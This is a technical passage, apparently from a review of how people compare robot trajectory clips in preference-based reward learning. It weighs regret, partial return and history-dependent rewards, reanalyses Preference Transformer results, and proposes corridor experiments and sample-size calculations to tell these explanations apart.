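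Regret therefore helped most when there were few choices to learn from. With more data, the 0.9 threshold may hide differences in the learned rewards. The destination and the sheep are worth 50 each and a short detour costs only a few dollars, so a policy can pass the threshold even if some of the smaller learned rewards are wrong.

The prediction losses are more direct evidence about how people choose than the policies learned from human choices, because regret can learn better policies without describing people better. Knox and colleagues also ran simulations on 100 random maps, where each learner received choices generated by the model it assumed. With 30 choices, regret produced near-optimal policies on 83 maps and partial return on 73. With 3,000 choices, the figures were 96 and 91. Partial return needed more data even when it described the simulated judge perfectly.

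The paper's appendix also compares regret with expected return, which Knox and colleagues included because they thought people might ignore the start of a segment. Regret matched or beat expected return at every training set size, both in how often the learned policy was near-optimal and in how often it beat random driving. This supports using regret to learn rewards in this task, but it doesn't show that the subjects gave the start its full weight, and the fitted weights suggest that they didn't.

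The advantage was less clear on new maps. Knox and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 100 random maps with the same hidden reward function. Regret and partial return performed similarly at four of the seven training-set sizes, and regret did better at the other three. The gap was largest when the data was split into 20 parts and into 5 parts, where partial return failed to produce a near-optimal policy about twice as often as regret did. But none of the differences in average score was statistically significant (p > 0.2 at every size), and they acknowledge that they can't claim regret is superior on these maps. The human choices used to learn the rewards came from a single map, so the test measures how well the learned rewards transfer, not whether people would judge other maps in the same way.

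## How strong is the evidence that human rewards themselves depend on history?

The subjects of the delivery study had learned a Markov reward, so their choices can't show whether people's own rewards depend on history. The case that they do rests mainly on two older papers. In 2022, Early and colleagues showed that a learner can recover a history-dependent reward when one exists. In 2023, Kim and colleagues fitted a model with memory to human comparisons and used it to train better agents.

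### Recovering a hidden state

Early and colleagues built five tasks in which the reward depends on a hidden state that accumulates over the trajectory. In four of them an agent moves around a square containing a treasure zone, and the learner receives only the agent's position and action:

- **Timer.** The treasure costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- **Moving.** The treasure zone slides left and right.
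- **Key.** The treasure pays only if the agent has already visited a second zone.
- **Charger.** The treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

In the fifth task, a spacecraft has to rest on a landing pad for 50 steps and then take off and hover.

No people took part. A program computed the total reward of each trajectory, and the learner received these totals instead of choices between pairs of trajectories. The models with memory were LSTMs, a type of neural network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. In the Key task, a memoryless network predicted the totals with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the LSTM design that did best overall. Randomly swapping some of the labels made the LSTM less accurate, but on all measures except one, it still beat a memoryless network trained on perfect labels until at least 30% of its own labels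 were wrong.

Regret can't explain this result, because the program only added up rewards, with no estimate of future ones. But the result isn't evidence about people, and in every task the hidden state is a fact about the world: the time, the treasure's position, the key, the charge or the time spent on the pad. Including this fact in the state would make the reward Markov.

In a preliminary test by Early and colleagues, a switch determined whether each step gave a reward. The memoryless network predicted the total rewards well when the data included the switch's position. It failed when the data included only the moments when the switch was pressed, although the switch worked in the same way. Early and colleagues call it a matter of taste whether the hidden state belongs to the evaluator's mind or to an environment that only the evaluator can see. The choice makes no difference to the learner,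 since the mathematics is the same, but that leaves open whether human rewards depend on history.

### Preference Transformer and its labels

Kim and colleagues used human choices. Their model, Preference Transformer, is built on the type of network behind current chatbots. Its segment statistic is a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards:

f(σ) = Σ wₜ rₜ.

The weights add up to 1, so equal attention across a 100-step clip gives each step a weight of 0.01. Kim and colleagues use the weights only to predict choices, and they then train the agent on rₜ alone.

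The authors provided the human labels themselves. They watched pairs of three-second clips, drawn at random from existing recordings, and chose the better clip or declared a tie. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs for each of 12 datasets. In four datasets a four-legged "ant" robot walks through a maze (AntMaze), in four a one-legged hopper or two-legged walker moves forward, and in four a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can.

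Kim and colleagues compared their model with a memoryless network, which receives the current state and action, and with a recurrent network, an LSTM designed by Early and colleagues. Both of these networks add up rewards with equal weights. Kim and colleagues then trained an agent on each learned reward and scored it with the benchmark's own measure of success. For the maze and walking tasks, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. They repeated everything with labels from a program that picked the clip with the larger total of the benchmark's Markov reward.

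| Tasks | Source of labels | Memoryless | Recurrent | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| AntMaze | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopper and walker | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopper and walker | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human labels, Preference Transformer beat the memoryless network on 10 of the 12 datasets, but the recurrent network did on only 6. If the gains came mainly from memory in people's rewards, the recurrent network should have beaten the memoryless one more consistently, although the recurrent network may be hard to train on a few hundred labels.

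These scores measure how well the agents perform, and Kim and colleagues don't report how well each model predicts choices it wasn't trained on. The benchmark's reward is also Markov, so an agent that followed a history-dependent human preference could score worse than one that ignored it. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence about what people want.

### Could regret explain the gains?

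In AntMaze, Preference Transformer beat the memoryless network by 29 points with human labels and by 24 with program labels. The program used neither memory nor foresight, so most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to human judgement. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model uses historical information to learn a better-shaped reward, which is easier for the agent to learn from.

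Regret could account for some of the rest. The written instructions told labellers to mark down an ant moving away from the goal, even if it was closer than the other ant. Walks R and L in the corridor present the same choice. A memoryless score can fit such judgements if the goal is fixed, but it isn't clear that AntMaze has one fixed goal. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* that its recordings assume a new random goal in each episode, while a bug gives every test episode the same goal. If labellers judged a clip by a goal that the model didn't receive, regret with a Markov reward could look like a reward with memory, as it did in the two corridors.

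The bug also makes the scores hard to interpret. When An and colleagues restored random goals, an agent trained on the true reward scored 1.5 to 14.5 points across the four datasets, down from 55 to 66.

Kim and colleagues show that their learned reward rises as the ant approaches the goal, and that the weights jump when it turns towards the goal or flips over. They take this as a sign that the model captures context and critical events. But expected future reward also changes at these moments, so a forward-looking judge with a Markov reward could produce the same pattern. In another example, the program ranked the ant closer to the goal higher, while the person preferred the other ant because the first had flipped over. Someone who expects a flipped ant to get no further would make the same choice, as would someone whose Markov reward includes a penalty for being upside down.

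The hopper and walker are better tests of memory because a memoryless network should be able to fit the human labels there if people judge by regret alone. The task doesn't change, and the network receives the robot's posture, speed and action. It doesn't receive the robot's horizontal position, but adding up the speeds still gives the distance travelled. Even so, Preference Transformer beat the memoryless network by 21 points with human labels and by only 0.5 with program labels.

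About 86% of that 21-point lead comes from one dataset, in which Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the memoryless network 11.6. The memoryless network's score varied widely across eight runs, with a standard deviation of 30.3. On the walker, the two models scored almost the same. On the robot arm, the average lead is 2 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs on a single dataset, so there is little difference to explain.

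### Later runs on the same human labels

Kim and colleagues released their labels, and other researchers have reused them. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) directly compares Preference Transformer with a learner that assumes regret, and also tests a memoryless learner that assumes partial return. An and colleagues reran Preference Transformer in 2023, as did Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025).

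The "replay" recordings below come from the training of a partly trained agent, and the "expert" recordings mix expert and weaker behaviour.

| Learner | Source of the score | Hopper, replay | Hopper, expert | Walker, replay | Walker, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, partial return | Kim and colleagues | 11.6 | 57.8 | 72.1 | 108.3 |
| Memoryless, partial return | *Contrastive Preference Learning* | 60.2 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 99.9 |
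| Preference Transformer | Kim and colleagues | 84.5 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 110.1 |
| Preference Transformer | An and colleagues | 59.7 | 67.8 | 43.3 (100 of the 500 labels) | 109.8 |
| Preference Transformer | *Contrastive Preference Learning* | 78.9 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 110.2 |
| Preference Transformer | Rajaram and colleagues | 74.5 | 89.6 | 74.4 | 109.7 |
| Contrastive preference learning, regret | *Contrastive Preference Learning* | 72.4 | 109.1 | 48.3 | 109.2 |

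The memoryless score of 11.6, which produced most of the original lead, rose to 60.2 in the other implementation. Preference Transformer then led by 19 points on that dataset, which is smaller than the 31-point lead Kim and colleagues had found there with program labels, where the reward cannot depend on memory. Averaged over all four datasets, the lead fell from 21 points to 8. The papers differ in how they tune and report their agents, so small differences between rows mean little.

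Contrastive preference learning, the regret-based method, averaged 85 points and Preference Transformer averaged 88. The regret-based method did much better on the hopper's expert data and much worse on the walker's replay data, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

The comparison also doesn't isolate memory from regret. Because they had few labels, the researchers first fitted a separate model to predict choices from whole segments, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. That model can capture any effect of order or history before the regret-based learner sees the data. The two methods also train their agents differently, so a gap in scores may not come from the preference model.

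*Contrastive Preference Learning* offers a possible reason for the poor walker result. It reports, based on discussions with Kim and colleagues, that a single user labelled this data using rules planned in advance, and that such choices may not follow regret. Choices made this way may also be weak evidence about the role of memory in people's spontaneous judgements.

Rajaram and colleagues give another reason not to infer human preferences from these scores. When they reversed 10% of the labels for the hopper's replay data, Preference Transformer's score rose from 74.5 to 86.3. When they reversed 40% of the labels for the walker's expert data, the reward that Preference Transformer learned had a slightly negative correlation with the benchmark's reward (−0.14), but the agent scored 93.7. An agent that learns from good recordings can do well even if its reward describes human preferences poorly.

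Recent work hasn't filled the gap. Rajaram and colleagues compare history-based reward models only with each other, not with a memoryless or regret-based model. *SP3O* has a forward-looking preference model, but its robot experiments use a simulated viewer. The 2023 comparison therefore appears to come closest to testing memory against regret on human labels, but it measured agents' scores rather than how well each model predicted held-out choices.

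### Other causes of an advantage for memory

Suppose that Preference Transformer's remaining advantage on the hopper is real. A history-dependent reward could cause it, but so could several other things.

The model may lack information that the labeller has. Labellers watched video, while the networks received a list of numbers. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether a memoryless network with a richer state would perform as well as one with memory.

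Labellers may also give some steps more attention than others. A labeller who mostly remembers one bad stumble can have a Markov reward and still make choices that an equal-weight sum of rewards doesn't predict. Preference Transformer weights the steps and the recurrent network doesn't, but they also differ in architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Kim and colleagues didn't test memoryless rewards with learned weights, which would have separated the effect of attention from that of memory.

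Comparisons could also be affected if people neglect the starting point, since random clips usually begin in different states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this by always showing pairs with the same start. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. Kim and colleagues didn't control for the start.

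Labellers' expectations may change during a clip, for instance after a robot's first mistake. This could matter most in the replay data, because the agent was still learning when it produced the recordings.

Finally, a reward that uses history may be easier to learn or to train an agent with. This is the only one of these causes with direct experimental support. The program's labels rule out memory in the reward, unequal attention, neglect of the start and changing expectations, and Preference Transformer still had large leads in AntMaze and on the hopper's replay data. None of the published ablations rules out any of these causes for the human labels.

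Another experiment gives slight evidence against history-dependent rewards. The best policy for such a reward may also need memory, so Kim and colleagues gave their agents the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. Preference Transformer's average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on the hopper and walker. They suspect the scores fell because they had kept settings tuned for agents without memory.

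### Where people's rewards plausibly do have memory

The best example from human labels is a double backflip. Kim and colleagues wanted the hopper to rotate twice in each jump. An agent trained with Preference Transformer did this after 300 human comparisons, but one trained with a memoryless reward failed. Whether a landing is good depends on how many rotations came before it, so if the state doesn't record that number, the reward needs memory. Regret also needs memory here, because the value of rotating again depends on the same count.

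This shows that people can want something that depends on history and can teach it through comparisons. But the researchers chose the goal because it depends on history, and they demonstrate the result with videos of the behaviour instead of a table of scores. The result doesn't show that memory affects judgements in tasks where nobody has asked for a particular sequence.

Preferences about order are equally plausible. An and colleagues labelled clips of a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot was supposed to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and open a cabinet, in that order. Their first rule was to prefer the robot that had completed more of these tasks in order. If the state shows which tasks are complete but not the order in which they were completed, a reward based on this rule needs memory. Here too, the labellers had adopted the preference before they watched the clips.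 An and colleagues tested Preference Transformer on these labels but not a memoryless reward, so their results don't show how much memory helped.

A labelling rule can also introduce memory unintentionally. Kim and colleagues told labellers to mark down a hopper that lands unsteadily, even if it travels further than the other one. If a labeller marks a clip down once however many bad landings it contains, only the first bad landing lowers its score. A memoryless sum subtracts the same amount for each of two identical landings, while a model with memory can subtract only for the first. The labeller's score would depend on earlier landings, but this might reflect the instructions more than how much the labeller dislikes a second bad landing.

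Early and colleagues suggest other cases, such as judges scoring a gymnastics routine, or a household robot's owner, whose mood and therefore preferences depend on what has happened that day. These are reasonable hypotheses, but Early and colleagues didn't test them on people.

They also cite Daniel Kahneman's psychological research on the peak–end rule, according to which people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one clip has rewards of −4 and −4, and another has −4, −4 and −1. Partial return favours the first, because the totals are −8 and −9. A person who averages the worst moment and the last would score the clips −4 and −2.5 and favour the second, even though it differs only by an extra unpleasant step.

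The reward for each step in this example is Markov, but how the person combines the rewards depends on the rest of the clip. The peak–end rule therefore supports unequal attention more directly than it supports a history-dependent reward. Applying the rule to robot clips also requires assuming that people compare someone else's behaviour in the same way that they remember their own experiences. In the same passage, Early and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Ariely and Carmon for the finding that people's evaluations of an experience include the future they anticipate, which is evidence for foresight as well.

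## Which comparisons would tell the explanations apart?

In the human studies so far, the clips in a pair usually differed in several ways, such as where they ended and what happened on the way, so a choice between them can reflect foresight, memory or both. To test whether people look ahead, an experimenter can use the same pair of clips and change the world outside them. To test whether earlier steps matter, the experimenter can keep the endings the same and change how the clips begin.

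Both tests compare choices in one condition with choices in another, so the experimenter does not need to know the person's reward. Researchers can therefore use them in tasks where nobody has taught people a reward, which was not possible with the delivery study's method.

### Four clips in three corridors

The corridor again has cells 0 to 5, and each step gives a reward of −1. Every clip has two steps. The opening step goes from cell 1 or cell 3 to cell 2, and the ending step goes from cell 2 to cell 1 or cell 3. Both clips in a pair have the same opening step, so a person chooses either between 1→2→3 and 1→2→1, or between 3→2→3 and 3→2→1.

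The exit is at cell 5 in the original corridor and at cell 0 in the mirrored corridor. A third version, the tunnel corridor, keeps the exit at cell 5 but adds a one-step tunnel from the left wall of cell 0 to the exit.

For the history-dependent reward, suppose the person dislikes turning back, so a step that reverses the previous one gives −2 instead of −1. Each table entry gives the probability that the person picks the clip ending in cell 3, first for the opening from cell 1 and then for the opening from cell 3.

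| Reward and judgement | Original corridor | Tunnel corridor | Mirrored corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, judges only the segment | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Dislikes turning, judges only the segment | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| No memory, judges by regret | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Dislikes turning, judges by regret | 0.98, 0.88 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.12, 0.02 |

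The last row uses optimal values that account for the dislike of turning. In the original corridor, after the opening from cell 1, continuing to cell 3 gives −1 and leaves two more steps, for a total of −3. Turning back to cell 1 gives −2. The agent must then turn again, for another −2, and take three more steps, for a total of −7. The difference of 4 gives the probability of 0.98.

Each move's outcome is certain here and the clips in each pair share a start, so change in expected return and bootstrapped return with correct values give the same numbers as regret. These comparisons therefore test for foresight in general, even if people underweight the starting point.

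### Changing the world outside the clips

Moving the exit changes the numbers only in the two rows where people judge by regret. Partial return predicts no shift, with or without memory, because the clips themselves stay the same.

Marklund and Van Roy's treasure grid is a thought experiment of this kind, in which the preferred path depends on whether the person believes the grid wraps around. The same approach would work with chess, another of their examples. An experimenter could show everyone the same moves but tell some viewers that a grandmaster will finish the game and others that a beginner will.

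Dandekar and colleagues came close to running this test on people when they showed their groups different videos of a car before the comparisons. But the crash video may have changed people's reward as well as their expectations, which moving an exit is less likely to do.

It can still do so, since someone might simply enjoy seeing the agent approach the exit marker, as the subjects of the delivery study may have done. The tunnel helps because it changes the best route without moving the marker. Such a person should still prefer the clip ending in cell 3 as strongly as before, while regret predicts that the preference for that clip drops from 0.88 to 0.5.

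A drop to 0.5 could also mean that the tunnel confused people and they started guessing. Making the corridor one cell longer, with the exit at cell 6, avoids this problem because regret then predicts a drop below 0.5, which guessing can't cause. Without a tunnel, regret still predicts a probability of 0.88. With the tunnel, cell 1 is two steps from the exit and cell 3 is three steps away, so the predicted probability falls to 0.27.

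A tunnel with a penalty of 10 for using it makes a good control. It looks much the same but is never worth taking, so regret predicts no change in people's choices. If their choices change anyway, people may just be drawn to tunnels.

A person could still have a separate reward for each layout, but with enough layouts this explanation becomes hard to distinguish from foresight, because the rewards would have to follow every change in the best route.

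If moving the exit has no effect, people may not look ahead, or they may have missed the change or assumed that the agent doesn't know about it. A viewer who expects the agent to walk past the tunnel has no reason to value cell 1 more highly. The experimenter should tell viewers what the agent knows and check afterwards that they understood the map.

### Changing the opening

In both rows without memory, the two numbers in each entry are equal. This is true of any task, provided that the two openings end in the same state, and it follows from the way each segment statistic adds up. Let o be the opening and e the ending. Each statistic can then be written as one part that depends only on the opening and another that depends only on the ending:

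f(o, e) = a(o) + b(e)

| Segment statistic | a(o) | b(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards in the opening | Rewards in the ending |
| Negated regret | Optimal advantages in the opening | Optimal advantages in the ending |
| Change in expected return | Rewards in the opening, minus V*(s₀) | Rewards in the ending, plus V*(sₙ) |
| Bootstrapped return, fixed expectations | Rewards in the opening | Rewards in the ending, plus V(sₙ) |

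Under the logistic rule, the difference between two segment statistics equals the log-odds of the choice, log[p / (1 − p)]. For two endings e₁ and e₂ after the same opening,

log-odds of e₁ over e₂ = [a(o) + b(e₁)] − [a(o) + b(e₂)] = b(e₁) − b(e₂).

The opening cancels, so replacing it with another that ends in the same state can't change the log-odds. This holds for any weight on the start value, and even if the person's value estimates are wrong, as long as they stay fixed. With discounting, b(e) is multiplied by γᵏ, where k is the number of steps in the opening, so the replacement must be as long as the original.

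A history-dependent reward can break the equality because the value of the ending, b(e, h), may depend on the memory h that the opening leaves. In the corridor, h is the direction of the last step. Someone who dislikes turning and judges only the segment has log-odds of +1 after the opening from cell 1 and −1 after the opening from cell 3.

If the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two segments' statistics, it must be the same after both openings, whether or not the formula is logistic. If we assume only that people choose the segment with the higher statistic more than half the time, the strength of the preference may change with the opening, but the preferred ending must stay the same.

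A reversed preference is therefore stronger evidence than a change in the strength of a preference, but a test that requires a reversal is less sensitive. In the original corridor, the person who dislikes turning and judges by regret prefers the clip ending in cell 3 after both openings, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88, so such a test would not detect that this person's reward depends on history.

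The tunnel corridor is better for this test because cells 1 and 3 are equally far from the exit. Foresight alone then gives 0.5 after both openings, so a dislike of turning produces a full reversal whether or not the person looks ahead.

### What else could make the opening matter?

Viewers' expectations may change as they watch. The earlier viewer who judges by bootstrapped return considers two robots equally likely, one that always walks right and one that moves at random. The reward is now −0.1 per step, which keeps the probabilities away from 1. In the original corridor, this viewer picks the clip ending in cell 3 with probability 0.87 after the opening from cell 1 and 0.69 after the opening from cell 3. After the opening from cell 3, the viewer already knows that the robot is random and learns nothing more about it from the ending.

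This viewer's reward is Markov, but the test would suggest that it depends on history. To prevent this, the experimenter can tell viewers that an expert takes over as soon as each clip ends. The viewer above would then pick the clip ending in cell 3 with probability 0.55 after both openings. The tunnel corridor alone does not prevent the error, because a viewer might see a turn as a sign that the robot will keep changing direction.

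Unequal attention can also distort the test's results. Suppose a viewer scores a clip by averaging its worst reward and its last, as in the peak–end rule. The opening is a single step with a reward of −4 for a bump or −1 for a smooth start. One ending has rewards of −3 then −1, and the other has −1 then −2.

| Opening | Score with ending (−3, −1) | Score with ending (−1, −2) | P(first ending preferred) |
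|---|---|---|---|
| Bump (−4) | −2.5 | −3 | 0.62 |
| Smooth start (−1) | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |

After the bump, the −3 no longer matters because it isn't the worst moment in the clip. The reward for each step is the same after both openings, so the change comes only from how the viewer combines the rewards. To avoid this, the openings should have the same rewards in the same order, as they do in the corridor. If people judge mistakes instead of rewards, the openings should also contain equally bad mistakes. The tunnel corridor is useful for this too, because each opening step has a regret of 2.

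Unequal noise can also make a memoryless judge seem to respond to the opening. If one opening is distracting enough to make people answer at random 20% of the time, a true probability of 0.88 appears as 0.80. Random answers can't reverse a preference, though, and they don't change an expected probability of 0.5.

The two openings also have to end in the same state. If the corridor shows a car with headlights, the car ends one opening facing right and the other facing left. A dislike of turning is then a Markov reward, because the state includes the car's direction. A plain disc avoids this problem because it has no facing direction. For a walking robot, the openings would have to match in posture and speed, which is much harder to arrange.

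Even a well-designed test can miss a history-dependent reward if both openings leave the memory in the same state. Suppose the person gives a bonus for the first visit to cell 0. Neither opening visits that cell, so switching between them has no effect. Switching also has no effect if the reward changes after a fixed number of steps, as in Early and colleagues' Timer task, because the openings are equally long. A null result therefore rules out only the kinds of memory that would differ after these two openings.

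Pooling people can also hide memory. If half dislike turning back and the other half enjoy it equally, their probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 average to 0.5 after each opening. Pooling also makes the results of moving the exit harder to interpret. If half the people judge by regret and half by partial return, the average falls from 0.69 in the original corridor to 0.31 in the mirrored one, which looks like weak foresight in everyone.

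Pooling can also create a false difference if different people see each opening. Suppose some people choose a given ending with probability 0.88 and others with probability 0.12, whatever the opening. If the first type makes up 60% of the group that sees one opening and 40% of the group that sees the other, the group averages are 0.58 and 0.42. Showing everyone both openings prevents this.

### Good luck and good decisions

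None of these comparisons separates regret from change in expected return. Separating them requires a task with random outcomes, where a bad decision can lead to a good outcome.

Suppose cell 2 of the original corridor contains a spring. Using it gives a reward of −1 and moves the agent to cell 4 or cell 0 with equal probability. Cell 4 is one step from the exit and cell 0 is five steps away, an average of three steps, so using the spring has an expected return of −1 − 3 = −4. Walking from cell 2 has a return of −3, so using the spring is a mistake with a regret of 1.

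An experimenter can show people a lucky jump and an unlucky one, or a lucky jump and an ordinary step to cell 3. The table gives the probability that people choose the lucky jump:

| Compared with | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlucky jump | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| A step to cell 3 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| A step to cell 3, if 90% of jumps reach cell 4 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

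The last two rows use the same clips and differ only in the odds. When 90% of jumps reach cell 4, using the spring is the right decision, so regret favours it. Change in expected return gives the same prediction at both odds, because the values of cells 3 and 4 don't depend on the spring. Bootstrapped return with correct values gives the same predictions as change in expected return in every row, because all the clips start in cell 2.

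Viewers have to know the odds and believe the landing is pure luck. If they mistake a lucky landing for skill, they may treat the jump as a good decision, and judging by regret will look like judging by outcome.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a related experiment on a delivery map with tunnels. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, at no cost. This gamble is worth taking only when the van is far from its destination. Three groups of ten people compared pairs of paths, and the groups differed only in the question they answered.

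| Question | Choices matching change in expected return | Choices matching regret |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | 69.4% | Not reported |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Not reported | 61.2% |

With the neutral question, the two models differed by 1.9 percentage points. If each person judged 50 pairs, as in the team's other experiments, that difference is fewer than ten choices, too few to show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Neither of the other two questions moved choices significantly towards the model it was meant to encourage. The question about where to start was meant to draw attention to outcomes, but it made people's choices significantly easier to predict from regret.

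Many of the pairs may also have been uninformative, because the two models can make different predictions only if a path involves chance. Pairs for which the models predict opposite preferences, such as a lucky jump and an ordinary step, would make a stronger test.

The wording of the question mattered more when the outcome of each move was certain. In another of the team's experiments, three groups of nine people each answered a different question about the same pairs. Partial return matched 54.8% of choices under the neutral question and 65.2% when people had to say which path had "better immediate outcomes". All the groups had learned the same rewards, so the way people judge a clip can change while the reward stays the same. Experiments that move an exit or swap an opening should therefore use the same question in every condition.

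### Fitting foresight and memory together

Existing data rarely contain such carefully matched clips. A researcher can instead fit a model that includes both explanations and see which parts help it predict new choices. The three-weight model that Knox and colleagues fitted to the delivery data needs only one more term:

f(σ) = w₁ V*(s₀) + w₂ Σ rₜ + w₃ V*(sₙ) + w₄ M(σ)

M(σ) measures one kind of memory, such as the number of times the agent turns back. Setting w₄ to 0 gives the three-weight model, which has partial return, bootstrapped return with correct values and regret as special cases. With w₁ and w₃ at 0 and w₄ negative, the formula describes someone who judges by partial return and dislikes turning back. These simpler models are all nested within the full one.

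The researcher fits the model to part of the data, with and without each term, and compares how well the versions predict the remaining choices. If adding a term lowers the log loss on those choices, it captures something the other terms don't.

If people both look ahead and have a history-dependent reward, the values should depend on the memory, or the fitted weights can be misleading. The person in the corridor who dislikes turning and judges by regret has log-odds of 4 and 2 in the original corridor, and −2 and −4 in the mirrored one. A model whose values leave out turning can match all four numbers exactly, but only if the end value has a weight of 1.5 instead of 1. The extra 0.5 comes from the penalty for turns still to come, but a researcher might conclude that this person overvalues the future.

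The clips also have to separate turning from regret. If agents turn back only when they are heading away from the exit, every turn adds to regret, and the data can't show whether people dislike turning or regret. The opening from cell 3 helps in the original corridor, because the agent that turns back is the one that gets closer to the exit.

### Testing on a new layout

A model that misdescribes how people judge can also predict new pairs well if those pairs come from the layout it was fitted to. Suppose people judge by regret and a researcher fits a memoryless per-step score in the original corridor. The fitted score is 2 higher for a step to the right than for a step to the left. For new choices in the same corridor between moving from cell 2 to cell 3 and moving from cell 2 to cell 1, the fitted model gives the move to cell 3 a probability of 0.88 and has a log loss of 0.37, the same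 log loss as the regret model.

In the mirrored corridor, people choose the step to cell 3 with probability 0.12, but the per-step score still predicts 0.88. Its log loss rises to 1.89, worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The regret model recalculates the values for the new exit, and its log loss stays at 0.37. Holding out whole layouts, unlike holding out pairs from the same layout, can therefore show that a per-step score learned to imitate regret.

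Testing on new layouts also helps evaluate history-dependent reward. A model that penalizes turning may have learned that people dislike turning, or only that turning was usually a mistake on the maps used for fitting. The new layouts should include some where turning back is the best move.

Knox and colleagues couldn't make this check with their cross-validation because every choice came from one map. Some pairs also appeared more than once, so splitting the data by choice can put the same pair in both the fitting and test sets. This matters little for a model with three weights, but a large sequence model could memorize the pairs.

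### How many choices are enough?

The number of choices needed depends mostly on how far apart the two probabilities are. A standard approximation for comparing two conditions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of independent choices in each condition. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

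In the peak–end example, the viewer chose the first ending with probability 0.5 after the smooth start and 0.62 after the bump. Detecting this difference takes

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2356) / 0.0144 ≈ 264

choices in each condition. If theory fixes one of the probabilities at exactly 0.5, a single condition with about 134 choices is enough.

Choices that are nearly certain carry less information. For the person who dislikes turning and judges by regret, changing the opening shifts the log-odds by 2 in both the original and tunnel corridors. In the original corridor, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.88, so detecting the difference takes about 94 choices per condition. In the tunnel corridor, they are 0.73 and 0.27, so about 15 per condition are enough.

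These figures assume that every choice is independent, but choices by the same person are not. Someone who happens to like the left side of the screen, or who misunderstood the rules, carries that into every answer. If each person makes m choices and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number of choices grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 choices per person and a correlation of 0.1, the number of choices needed per condition rises by a factor of 5.9, from 264 to about 1,560. That takes 32 people instead of the six needed if all choices were independent. At the same correlation, ten people making 50 choices each provide as much information as about 85 independent choices. The correlation in the tunnel experiment may have been higher or lower than 0.1, but groups of ten are unlikely to detect small differences.

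Showing both conditions to the same people reduces the problem, because a general liking for one ending affects both conditions equally and cancels out. People still differ in how strongly they respond to the change, so the number of people still matters. Showing someone the same pair many times adds little, since they may remember their earlier answer. Mirror images and new maps allow more choices per person without exact repeats.

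## What does a learner get wrong when it assumes the wrong explanation?

Few teams that train agents from human comparisons test how their labellers judge. They pick a preference model, usually partial return, and hope it is close enough. How much a wrong choice harms the agent's learning depends on how people really judged and on whether the agent stays in the task they judged.

### People judge by regret, the learner assumes partial return

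In this case the learner fits a score for each step, treats the scores as rewards and trains an agent to maximize their sum. But the scores are estimates of the optimal advantage, A*. Knox and colleagues worked out the consequences of this mistake in their 2023 paper on optimal advantage.

If the estimates are exact, the agent loses nothing in the original task. The best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores below 0. Later steps can't make up for a negative score, so the best policies stay the same.

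The exact advantage is easier to learn from than the true reward. In the corridor with its exit at cell 5, an agent learning from the true reward by trial and error gets −1 for a step in either direction, so it has to reach the exit many times before it can tell the directions apart. With A* as the reward, it gets 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left, so one step is enough to tell them apart. Using A* as the reward is potential shaping with V* as the potential, which Ng, Harada and Russell singled out in 1999 as especially helpful.

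Estimated advantages can speed up learning even when they contain some error. Knox and colleagues estimated advantages from 100,000 noiseless comparisons in each of 100 random grid tasks and trained agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The agents learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantages (p < 0.00003 for both differences).

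Errors do more harm when they move the highest score in a state away from 0. Comparing segments of equal length can't reveal a constant c added to every score, so in the corridor the learner may score a step right as c and a step left as c − 2. Stepping one way and then back totals 2c − 2. If c is 0, that total is −2, and an agent that plans ahead heads for the exit. If c is 1.5, the total is 1, and the same agent never leaves. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score, without planning, walks to the exit whatever c is.

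Knox and colleagues generalize this to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In a deterministic, undiscounted task, an agent that treats the scores as rewards will never finish if some loop has a positive total, and will always finish if every loop has a negative one. Either behavior can be a mistake, because the best policy finishes in some tasks and continues forever in others.

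In 1,080 runs on 90 grids of at most ten cells, with 10 to 1,000 comparisons per run, planning with the scores as rewards and taking the highest-scoring action gave different results in only 75 runs. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them, and in the other two both were close to optimal. Treating the scores as rewards was therefore usually harmless in these grids, but one loop with a positive total is enough to keep an agent circling, and larger tasks have many more loops.

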